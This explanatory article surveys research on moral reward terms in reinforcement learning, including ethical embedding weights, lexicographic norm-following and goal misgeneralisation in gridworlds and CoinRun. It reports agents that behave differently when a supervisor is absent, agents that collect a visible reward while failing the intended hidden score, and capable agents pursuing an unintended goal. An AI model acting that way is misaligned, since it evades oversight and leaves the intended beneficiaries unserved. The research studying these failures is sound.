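# Does behaviour trained on a moral reward in gridworlds carry over to realistic settings with many agents and imperfect information?

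## Moral rewards, gridworlds and what "carrying over" means

A moral reward is a term that researchers add to an artificial agent's reward so that the agent learns to treat others well while doing its own job. The idea comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral conduct into machines. Many of the experiments take place in very small simulated worlds, such as a board of a few dozen cells or a two-player game with two moves. In realistic settings, agents deal with many others, some of them strangers, see only part of what is going on, and run into situations that no designer foresaw. How much of the good behaviour carries over to these settings is an open question. The question is easy to get wrong because "carrying over" can mean several things, and an experiment normally tests only one of them.

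Whether trained behaviour carries over to new settings matters more for morality than for most skills. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* that ordinary machine learning has a specific task and a clear measure of success, whereas moral preferences are general and abstract and ought to apply in whatever situation the agent meets. A program that plays only one video game well is still good at that game, but an agent that shares food on one map and hoards it on the next has not learned to share in the intended sense.

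### Reward, policy and the moral weight

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A gridworld is a simulated world made of cells, in which agents move and act in discrete steps. For example, two agents might share a five-by-five board on which apples grow, with a strong agent that picks an apple almost every time it tries and a weak one that mostly fails. At each step, the strong agent moves one cell, picks an apple, or hands one to the weak agent if the two are neighbours. The program that runs the world then gives the strong agent a number called the reward, which is +1 for picking an apple and −1 for giving one away.

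The strong agent begins by acting more or less at random. It gradually shifts towards actions that led to more reward, until it settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. It maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with later ones counting for less: r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …, where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. Because the rewards above include nothing for giving, an agent that learns successfully gathers everything and gives nothing, and the weak agent starves.

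So the designer adds a second number, say +1 for every apple that reaches a hungry neighbour. Call the task reward R0 and the moral reward term Re. The agent now maximises

R0 + w·Re

where w, the moral weight, sets how much the moral term counts. Giving an apple to a neighbour costs 1 and earns w, so the strong agent keeps its apples while w is below 1 and gives them away once w is above 1. The notation is that of Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, who look for the lowest weight that works, since a large one can stop agents from learning their own task.

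This design is common but not the only one. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) lists a separate ethics signal, used alongside rewards such as profit or efficiency, as one of three trends. Other researchers give no reward for good conduct and only constrain or penalise bad conduct, and many who work with several agents equate ethical behaviour with the benefit of the group. A penalty can be written as a negative Re, but R0 + w·Re cannot express a strict prohibition, because a large enough task reward can always outweigh the penalty for a breach.

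### Several agents at once

The apple example treated the weak agent as part of the scenery. When all the agents act and learn, the standard model is the Markov game. It has n agents and a set S of possible states; in the apple world a state records where both agents stand, which cells hold apples and how many apples each agent carries. Every agent i has its own set of actions Ai, and all of them act at the same moment. A transition function

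T: S × A1 × … × An → Δ(S)

takes the current state and everybody's actions and returns a probability for each possible next state (Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over S). Each agent i then receives its own reward ri, which depends on the state and on what everyone did. With a single agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process, the textbook setting of reinforcement learning.

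*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines a Markov game as partially observable if the agents see only observations given by a function O(s), not the state s itself. If the strong agent sees only the cells next to it, it can't tell whether a neighbour three cells away is starving or well fed, so its policy has to treat both cases alike, however much it is rewarded for helping. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes "imperfect information", where knowledge of the state is private, as in poker, from "incomplete information", where the rules are not common knowledge. Learning agents usually start out knowing neither the full state nor the rules, and training mainly teaches them the rules.

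Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, note that if all agents but one keep fixed policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the others' behaviour is part of the environment. The policy it learns is therefore a reply to those particular partners, and if they are replaced, it has a new problem to solve even in the same gridworld. The policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to all the others, so that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

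An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the two motives for defecting greed (exploiting a cooperator) and fear (being exploited by a defector). Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which every agent gains by acting selfishly but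 all lose if all do so. Formally, the single round is a Markov game with one state and one step, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out.

If the moral term Re is the total of both players' payoffs, it is an outcome-based moral reward, since it depends only on results. With weight w on Re, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6w for cooperating and 4 + 4w for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 4w for cooperating and 1 + 2w for defecting. In both cases, cooperating gives the higher reward when w exceeds 1/2, so mutual cooperation becomes the equilibrium.

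That threshold depends on the exact payoffs. In Tennant and colleagues' version of the game, each player gets 2 for mutual defection and an exploited cooperator gets 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas, and a selfish player defects in both. But the same calculation now compares 3 + 6w with 4 + 5w, and 1 + 5w with 2 + 4w, so w has to exceed 1 for cooperation to win either comparison. A designer who chose w = 0.7 for the earlier version would get cooperation there but defection in this one.

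Tennant and colleagues avoid having to choose a weight by training their moral agents on the moral reward alone, without the game payoff. One of their rewards is the payoff total just described. Another is norm-based, meaning it depends on whether an action breaks a rule. The agent loses 5 points whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

### Why researchers use gridworlds

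*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of environments built around eight safety problems, such as avoiding side effects and behaving the same with and without a supervisor. The boards are at most ten by ten, the agent has four moves, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The paper keeps the environments this simple to make the learning problem very easy and to limit confounding factors. This helps researchers see what went wrong when an agent does something harmful, because the difficulty of learning the task is rarely a good explanation.

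Leike and colleagues train the agent on a visible reward and use a hidden performance function to measure what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent can take a shortcut over a particular tile. The visible reward deducts 30 points for this only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes, while the performance function deducts them every time. The researchers trained two deep-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on all the environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm was designed to prevent it. Adding a moral reward term is, in effect, an attempt to move part of the hidden score into the visible reward.

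Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that misbehaves in so simple a world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Passing the checks does not support a matching prediction of success. They also warn that each performance function fits its own environment and does not necessarily generalise to other instances of the same problem. They left out multi-agent problems, which proved harder to specify as gridworlds, so their suite offers little evidence about scaling up to settings with many agents.

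Julia Haas, a philosopher, proposed "moral gridworlds" in 2020 for a different purpose. Her proposal was theoretical and described a suite of environments in which agents learn to value and respond to moral content. The one she worked out as an illustration uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A proposer who cares only about money offers the least that the other will accept. In Haas's fairness gridworld, the agent has to learn a trade-off between profit and fair dealing. She argued that such learning is a good way to model moral cognition and a promising approach to aligning AI with human values. On her account, the game appears to track fairness without explaining how fairness works, but the gridworld needs only a benchmark of human behaviour for the agent to match.

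An agent could therefore match the benchmark for the wrong reasons, and Haas later worked with Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) on a way to detect such an agent. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* starts from the idea that morally motivated behaviour should persist even as the agent has to give up more for it. An agent may give away an apple when apples are plentiful without having learned much about giving, so the researchers measure how sensitive trained agents are to the size of the sacrifice.

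### What might carry over, and across what

Suppose the strong agent on the five-by-five board has learned to feed the weak one, and a designer wants the same behaviour on a large board with many agents. The designer might try to carry over four things.

- The trained policy, used in the new setting without further training. This is policy transfer. It can fail because the agent loses its skills, or because it keeps gathering efficiently and stops giving (a case of goal misgeneralisation, where the skill survives and the intended goal does not).
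- The definition of the moral term. "The sum of everyone's payoffs" still has a meaning with fifty agents, if somebody can compute it. "Do not defect against a cooperator" needs translating, since no action on an apple board bears the label "defect". Is it defection to take the last apple near a weaker agent?
- The moral weight. On the small board a weight just above 1 was enough when the weak agent stood in the next cell. If feeding it takes a ten-step detour, and the strong agent could have picked two apples in that time, delivering one apple costs 3 points, and the weight has to exceed 3. The same w that produced sharing on a small board can produce none on a large one.
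- The training procedure, which the designer runs again from the start in the new setting. If good behaviour comes out there too, that is method transfer.

Policy transfer and method transfer serve different practical needs. Rerunning the training procedure in a new setting requires a simulator of that setting, a moral term that can be computed inside it, and permission for the agent to behave badly while it learns. A research group with a bigger gridworld has all three, but a company about to release an agent among the public may have none and would then have to rely on the policy it has already trained.

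The setting can also change in four ways, each of which causes a different problem. First, the world may be larger. Even on the five-by-five board, two agents can stand in 600 arrangements, and if ten cells may or may not hold an apple, there are more than 600,000 states. Second, the agent may get less information, so that states requiring different behaviour look the same to it. Third, it may face unfamiliar partners or more of them. Adding a third agent to the same board raises the number of states to about 14 million. Finally, the agent itself may be of a different kind, such as a language model instead of the table of numbers used in the original experiment.

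An agent's design can make policy transfer impossible. In the matrix-game experiments of Tennant and colleagues, an agent observes only the last pair of moves, which gives four possible states, and chooses between two actions. Its whole policy comes from a table of eight numbers. The table has no entries for positions on a board, so the policy could not run in a gridworld. Only the definition of the moral term, the weight (where there is one) and the procedure could be carried over.

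### Which combinations researchers have tested

The cleanest test of a policy on a changed map uses a reward with no moral term. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the test map shifts the bridge by one cell. They deliberately trained on a single map, because training on many variants would have made the test map just another variant. Both algorithms had difficulty reaching the best possible return on the group of problems that includes this one. If moving a bridge by one cell is a challenge for an agent whose reward is completely specified, there is little reason to expect a moral habit to survive a change of map automatically.

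Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model with a moral reward on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that certain moral strategies generalised to several other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove generalisation. The objection seems right about how far the result reaches, but the result still shows that some strategies survived a change of payoffs, although the test games were as small as the training game.

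Agents have had mixed results when their partners change. Tennant and colleagues report that, in earlier work, two kinds of agent that cooperate with their own kind were exploited by other types: those of Foerster and colleagues, which take into account how their opponent learns, and those of Hughes and colleagues, whose reward includes an aversion to unequal payoffs. They also report that McKee and colleagues' agents learned more robust and general strategies when trained in populations with diverse social preferences. In their own experiments, Tennant and colleagues used the same definitions of moral reward in three different games, but the agents learned each game separately, so the experiments test whether the definitions and the procedure carry over, not whether a learned policy does.

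The fullest test of a procedure in a larger world used a modified version of the original. The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantees that agents learn to behave ethically, but it assumes that they see the full state and learn optimally, and it does not scale far. To handle a larger apple-gathering game with five agents and partial observability, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues kept the overall plan, replaced the way it finds the ethical policy and the weight, and gave up the guarantee. The new procedure worked for both populations they tried in that game, with a weight of 2.5 for one and about 1.72 for the other, so the procedure carried over between populations but the weight did not. The test doesn't show whether a policy would carry over, because the agents of each population trained from scratch in their own environment.

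None of these experiments trains a policy on a moral reward in a small world and then runs it, without further training, in a larger, partially observable world with many unfamiliar agents. Their separate successes don't together show that such a policy would still behave well. A training procedure can succeed every time a designer reruns it in a new world, even if every policy it produces fails on a slightly different map, because each run fits its policy to its own world. And a policy that copes with new payoffs is no evidence that training would still produce good behaviour among fifty agents who are all learning at once.

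## Setting the moral reward and rebuilding it in a larger world

To reproduce good behaviour from a small world in a larger one, a designer has to decide again what the moral term rewards and how much weight it gets relative to the task reward. Researchers have studied what to reward mostly in two-player matrix games, where there are only two moves to judge, and how to weight it mostly in gridworlds, where agents also have a task to complete.

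### What the moral term pays for

Tennant and colleagues based their moral rewards on three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone, deontological ethics by whether it follows a duty, and virtue ethics by whether it expresses a trait such as fairness or kindness. A utilitarian reward is outcome-based and a deontological one is norm-based. A virtue-based reward can be either, because the designer must choose how to measure the trait. Their equality reward is outcome-based because it depends on the payoffs, while their kindness reward is norm-based because it depends only on the agent's move. A mixed reward combines equality and kindness.

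The table defines the five rewards and gives the value of each for one round of the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The mixed reward uses β = 0.5.

| Reward | Definition | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
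|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the two payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | +5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with the kindness bonus scaled down to 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

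Tennant and colleagues paired every kind of agent with every other kind, and with a selfish agent that learned from the game payoff. Each pairing had 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even with a selfish partner that exploited them in every run.

The equality agents did worse. Two of them playing each other ended in mutual defection in half of the runs, and they exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. The researchers attribute this to slow learning, since much longer training brought the equality agents to full cooperation. Learning may have been slow because an equality agent gets the same reward of 1 for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, so two equality agents that have started to defect lose nothing by continuing. The mixed agents avoided this problem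 and were essentially indistinguishable from the kindness agents. With β at 0.5, a mixed agent gets more reward for cooperating than for defecting, both when its partner cooperates (1 against 0.2) and when its partner defects (0.7 against 0.5).

The same reward definitions also produced cooperation in two other games, a volunteer's dilemma and a stag hunt. This is an easy case of method transfer. In all three games, cooperating raises the sum of the payoffs whatever the partner does, so it is always the best choice for a utilitarian agent. The deontological and kindness rewards don't depend on the payoffs, so they are the same in all three games.

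Four differently defined rewards also led to the same behaviour. The deontological and kindness agents raised the total payoff as much as the utilitarian agents did, although their rewards don't include it. Because the agents had only two moves to choose from, the experiment can't distinguish an agent that follows a rule from one that maximises the total. On an apple board, the two would behave differently. Giving an apple to a well-fed neighbour satisfies a rule of kindness but feeds nobody who needs it. Calculating the utilitarian sum also requires information about everyone's payoff, which an agent with a limited view may not have.

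Because these agents learned from the moral reward alone, the size of the bonus or penalty did not affect which policy was best for a deontological or kindness agent. A bonus of 50 would have favoured the same moves as a bonus of 5. Once an agent also earns a task reward, the size matters a great deal, and the designer needs a way to set it.

### How ethical embedding finds the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proposed ethical embedding, a procedure that computes the moral weight w so that the designer doesn't have to guess it. The designer starts with a world that gives R0 and Re as separate rewards, and turns it into one where agents receive the single reward R0 + w·Re and behaving well is in each agent's own interest. Because the procedure changes the world and not the learning algorithm, it is useful when other people will train the agents and the designer can't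 control how they do it.

The procedure is meant to produce a particular kind of Nash equilibrium. In an ethical equilibrium, no agent can increase its own moral return (the sum of its moral rewards over time) by changing only its own policy. In a best-ethical equilibrium, the agents also do as well as they can at their own tasks without giving up any of that moral return. In the apple world, agents in a best-ethical equilibrium would give as much as the moral term rewards and otherwise gather as efficiently as possible.

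Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Compute a reference policy for all the agents, one that puts the moral objective first and the task second.
2. Search for the smallest weight w at which this reference policy is an equilibrium under the reward R0 + w·Re.
3. Build the world with that single reward and release it for training.

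A large weight on the moral reward keeps agents from learning their own tasks, interferes more with the original world, and may cost more to pay out in deployment.

The original version finds the exact minimum weight. According to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, it guarantees ethical behaviour only if agents see the full state, the learning algorithm reliably converges on the best response, and every agent has an optimal behaviour that does not depend on what the others do. Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state, meets the convergence requirement.

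The approach seems to rely heavily on the assumption that each agent's best behaviour is the same whatever the others do. The definition requires only one equilibrium of the finished world to be best-ethical. Others may not be, and agents learning together could settle into one of those. The assumption largely removes this risk, but in most social situations the best thing to do depends on what other people are doing.

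The convergence assumption fails because the agents need neural networks, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues know of no deep-learning algorithm that keeps the necessary guarantee. The alternative, a table with an entry for every state, is impractical on a large board. Their approximate version follows the same three steps with neural networks, but its equilibria are approximate and its weight is an estimate, so the guarantee no longer holds.

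### From 12 cells to 512

They tested it in the Ethical Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples and need a certain number to survive. Efficient agents always collect an apple when they step on it, while inefficient ones often lose it. Agents with a surplus can put apples in a public donation box, and others can take them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had used a 3×4 grid with two agents. The new version has a 16×32 grid and five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent sees only a 9×9 area, less than a sixth of the board.

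The task reward adds 1 point for each apple the agent obtains, and deducts 1 for each apple it donates and for every step until it has 15 apples. The moral term adds 0.7 if the agent donates when it has enough to survive, and deducts 1 if it takes an apple from the box without needing it. This term is norm-based because it depends on the agent's actions and its own stock of apples, not on whether the recipients survive.

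These numbers give a rough idea of how large the weight w needs to be. An agent that donates an apple loses 1 and gains 0.7w, so donating brings a net gain only if w is above about 1.43. An agent that takes an apple without need gains 1 and loses w, so taking stops being worthwhile once w is above 1. An agent with a surplus can't gain by donating an apple and taking it straight back, since each round trip loses 0.3w. Walking to the box adds a further loss in each case.

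Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained the agents with a weight of 10 to get the reference policy, then trained them again with a weight of 0 to see what the agents would do without a moral term. Each run lasted 80,000 episodes of 500 steps and used independent PPO, a deep-learning method in which every agent learns separately. The table shows the results for the two efficient agents, numbers 3 and 5, together with the run at the weight the researchers eventually chose.

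| Weight | Agent 3: task return | Agent 3: moral return | Agent 5: task return | Agent 5: moral return | Runs in which all five survive | Runs ending with a full donation box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −137.98 | 20.92 | −164.65 | 15.33 | 100% | 96% |
| 0 | −92.82 | −0.53 | −125.33 | −0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.6 | −124.56 | 20.93 | −138.02 | 15.95 | 100% | 95% |

An agent's total return is its task return plus w times its moral return, so it forms a straight line as w grows. For agent 5, the reference policy gives −164.65 + 15.33w and the selfish one gives −125.33 − 0.28w. The two are equal when

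−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

which gives 15.61w = 39.32, or w ≈ 2.5. Below this weight agent 5 does better in the selfish population, and above it in the giving one. The same calculation for agent 3 gives about 2.1. The three inefficient agents do better under the reference policy at any weight, because they are the ones who need the apples. The procedure takes the highest of the individual results, so agent 5, the most reluctant giver, determines the weight for everybody.

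The researchers added a small margin to the weight, bringing it to 2.6, and trained all five agents again. All five survived in 100% of runs, compared with 0% without the moral term. In 1,000 simulations, no agent took an apple it did not need from the box. Compared with the selfish population, the two efficient agents together lost about 44 points of task return, and the three inefficient agents gained about 617. A weight of 10 brought no more moral return than 2.6 did, and the efficient agents ended up 13 and 27 points worse off at their own task.

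A weight of 2.6 works, but it is probably not the smallest that does. It was the first positive candidate in the search, which stopped when it passed. The calculation also used a reference policy trained at weight 10, whose agents did their own task worse than necessary, so it overstated how much agents lose by giving. With the policy found at 2.6 as the reference instead, the lines cross at about 0.8 for agent 5 and 1.5 for agent 3. A weight of 1.5 is just above 1.43, where the reward for a single donation equals what the agent loses by making it. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues did not train agents at 1.5, so whether that weight would work is a guess.

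The calculation also doesn't establish an equilibrium, because it only compares a population in which the efficient agents give with one in which nobody does. An equilibrium requires that agent 5 would not gain by turning selfish while the other four carried on as before. The evidence for this is indirect. The five agents trained separately and each could have learned to stop giving, but the two efficient ones still gave.

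Only the method transferred to the larger board, since no policy from the 3×4 board ever ran there. Without the guarantee, a designer can't know before training that the agents will learn to give, and has to train them and check. A designer who can't train agents in the setting where they will work can't do that check either.

### A weight that fits one population and fails another

In their companion study, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues ran the procedure for the two populations whose weights came out at 2.5 and about 1.72. Both had the same board, five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and a box that holds 15. Efficient agents succeeded in 85% of their attempts to gather an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. The populations differed in their share of efficient agents, which was 40% in one and 80% in the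 other.

This time the researchers found the weight by halving an interval. They started with the range from 0 to 10, trained agents at the midpoint, and kept the lower half if the weight passed and the upper half if it failed. A weight passed if the agents' combined moral return came within 4 points of the reference policy's. The search ended with the intervals 2.34 to 2.5 for the population with few efficient agents and 1.56 to 1.72 for the other. Those end points leave only one possible result for each test along the way:

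| Test | Weight tried, 40% efficient | Result | Weight tried, 80% efficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | passes | 5 | passes |
| 2 | 2.5 | passes | 2.5 | passes |
| 3 | 1.25 | fails | 1.25 | fails |
| 4 | 1.875 | fails | 1.875 | passes |
| 5 | 2.1875 | fails | 1.5625 | fails |
| 6 | 2.34375 | fails | 1.71875 | passes |

The fourth test is the important one. A weight of 1.875 was enough when most agents were efficient but too small when most were not, even though the board, rules, moral term and number of agents were the same. If a designer tuned the weight for a mostly efficient population and kept it for one with fewer efficient agents, the agents would give less than the designer intended.

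A likely explanation is that the few efficient agents each had to do much more. Under the reference policy, each efficient agent earned a moral return of about 17.6 when there were two of them and about 7.1 when there were four. The first few donations are easy, since an agent can make them when it happens to be near the box with apples to spare. Later donations probably require special trips, and a weight just large enough to motivate the easy donations won't motivate those trips.

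The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers trained agents only once at each weight, and deep reinforcement learning can give different results when a run is repeated. The 4-point tolerance was also looser for the population with 80% efficient agents, where it amounts to about 14% of the combined reference return, compared with about 10% for the population with 40%. This could account for part of the gap between 2.5 and 1.72. The 2.6 from the other experiment does not confirm the 2.5, because although both populations had two efficient agents out of five, the survival thresholds were 15 and 40 apples.

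The reward weights carried over to a different learning algorithm. The search for them used MAPPO, which trains the agents together, and the final test used independent PPO. All five agents survived in 100% of runs in the population with few efficient agents and in 98% in the other population, compared with 10% and 66% for agents trained without the moral term. This supports the claim that an environment designer can leave the choice of algorithm to others, but the test covered only one change of algorithm.

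Good totals can still hide a bad result for one agent. In the population with four efficient agents, the one inefficient agent had a task return of −18.10 in the finished world, compared with −7.93 under the reference policy. It nearly always survived, but it seems to have spent longer short of apples. A test on the combined moral return can't detect this, because the inefficient agent contributes almost nothing to that sum.

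All of this evidence comes from variants of one game. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to test the procedure in other environments, but they say researchers will first have to build them, because multi-agent environments with ethical considerations do not exist.

### Can a weighted sum express an obligation?

The gathering game shows why a weighted sum can't express a strict prohibition. At a weight of 2.6, an agent that takes an apple without need loses 2.6 points and gains 1, so the agents don't do it. If an apple were worth 3 points, an agent that took it without need would gain 0.4 points overall.

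Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues that such trade-offs may be acceptable for ethical values, which often involve compromise, but not for norms, which are obligations. He also considers but rejects setting the reward to zero whenever the agent breaks a norm. An agent facing a negative reward could then raise it to zero by breaking a norm, and a second violation would carry no further penalty.

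In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object more fundamentally that a reward can represent how good an action is, but not that the action is wrong. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across all areas where people make such judgements. It distinguishes evaluative concepts, such as good and bad, from deontic ones, such as right and wrong. Good and bad come in degrees, and something can be neither, but right and wrong do not come in degrees, and on the standard view every action is one or the other. A reward is a number that can always be a little higher or lower, so an action can count as right only indirectly, by belonging to the policy that maximises the moral reward.

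They add that a single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person should apologise to the friend afterwards. If a designer converts both considerations into points and adds them up, no one can tell from the total that there were two.

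For the same reason, Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the agent learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it infers mix game points with moral penalties, so there is no separate moral standard for judging its behaviour. The environment that ethical embedding produces also has a single blended reward, but the designer still has the separate moral term and the reference policy, and can use them to say what the agents ought to have done. Embedding therefore seems less vulnerable to this criticism, at least as long as someone keeps the moral term and the reference policy.

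Lexicographic methods avoid the trade-off by ranking the objectives and using a lower-ranked one only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Alcaraz builds an agent that keeps separate estimates of each action's expected task reward and expected number of norm violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected task reward.

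His example is an autonomous taxi with a customer waiting nearby. Stopping on the road is worth 100 points but breaks a parking rule, and driving at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving to a parking spot is worth 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, and neither breaks a rule. The agent drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h, and would do so even if stopping on the road were worth a million points.

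In a simple version of this taxi world, with a single agent and three norms on a small 10×10 grid, the agent quickly learned to avoid violations and came close to the best reward possible without any. The companion study by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues gives better evidence that lexicographic learning can work in a larger world. They computed their reference policies with a lexicographic algorithm for several agents, and under those policies all five agents survived in 100% and 99% of runs.

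Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the lexicographic approach in later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to the alternatives they examine, because it allows for several moral rewards at once. But they object that the ranking is fixed. In the example above, saving a child comes before keeping a promise, but in other situations promises might matter more than welfare. Alcaraz partly addresses this problem by allowing norms to have exceptions. The rule against stopping on the road lapses for a taxi in service, but applies again if there is a parking spot nearby. Whether a norm applies can therefore depend on the context, but the ranking of two norms that both apply still can't change.

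A strict ranking is also very sensitive to small differences. The agent chooses an action with a slightly lower risk of a violation no matter how much worse it is for the task, and in a half-trained agent the difference may be only an estimation error. Alcaraz therefore proposes a variant with a tolerance δ. With δ = 0.3, the agent prefers an action with 0.2 expected violations and a task reward of 15 to one with no expected violations and a reward of 10, but it still excludes an action with 1 expected violation at any reward. This brings back a limited trade-off, but the limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that makes many decisions could still accumulate many violations.

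The two approaches are more alike than the debate suggests, because ethical embedding begins with a policy that puts morality first and then looks for a weight that reproduces it. Within one world, where the temptations are limited, a large enough weight can lead to the same behaviour as a strict ranking. If the world changes, larger temptations or a different mix of agents can make that weight too small, as the gathering game showed. A ranking has no weight to retune, but it has to be part of the agent's own learning algorithm, so a designer who controls only the environment can't impose it.

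The choice also depends on the type of moral term. A ranking suits prohibitions, because an agent can satisfy them completely and then pursue its own task. With an outcome-based term, such as the sum of everyone's payoffs, some action would nearly always raise the sum a little further. An agent that ranked this sum first would rarely find two actions tied, so its own task would hardly ever influence what it did.

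## What the agent learns from the moral reward

In the larger gathering game, the agents did what the moral term rewards on the board where they trained. This doesn't tell us what they learned to aim for, because several different aims can earn the same moral reward on one board. An agent that has learned the wrong aim looks well behaved until something in its environment changes.

### Many goals, one reward

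Suppose that on the five-by-five board with a strong agent and a weak one, the weak agent can't walk during training and always sits on the top left corner tile. The rewards are the same as before, with a moral weight of 2. The strong agent could learn to find the weak agent and hand it the apple, or to walk to the top left corner and hand over the apple there. The rewards for picking an apple and giving it away cancel out, so both policies earn 2 points per delivered apple on every training board, wherever the apples grow.

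A larger moral weight doesn't help. At w = 20, both policies earn 20 points per apple. Training compares policies by the reward they collect, so it can't distinguish these two, and the designer's intentions affect training only through the reward. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which policy the agent learns depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the learning algorithm, and on chance factors such as the network's random starting values.

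In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues expect the unintended goal to be easier to learn in many cases, because it may depend on simpler features or give the agent feedback more often. In the apple world, the corner is in the same place on every board, but the agent has to learn to recognise its weak neighbour.

Suppose the weak agent recovers enough to walk to the middle of the board. Under the first policy, the strong agent follows the weak agent. Under the second, the strong agent gathers apples as efficiently as before but takes them to an empty corner, while the weak agent starves a few cells away.

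This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues define as an agent getting a low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The designer may have written the reward correctly, so that it would still be highest for the right behaviour if computed on the new board. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended behaviour in the new setting, since otherwise it has only lost a skill. Their definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

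Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its skill. They calculate whether the agent's path is better explained by its heading for a particular cell or by its following an arbitrary rule with no destination. They tested this on a 20×20 grid with paths they had constructed to represent each kind of failure. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the agent had a destination when the path led to the wrong cell, and about 7% when the path wandered at random after a change of starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large worlds, and the researchers say that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the framework.

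### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. The game has no moral content, which makes the result easier to interpret because it is clear what the reward is for.

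Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they also made the end wall passable, the agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to go to the wall where the coin used to be.

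In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent therefore probably ran into most of its coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that its small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a company's proprietary algorithm, but other evidence supports their figures for the standard agent. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their agent collected nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

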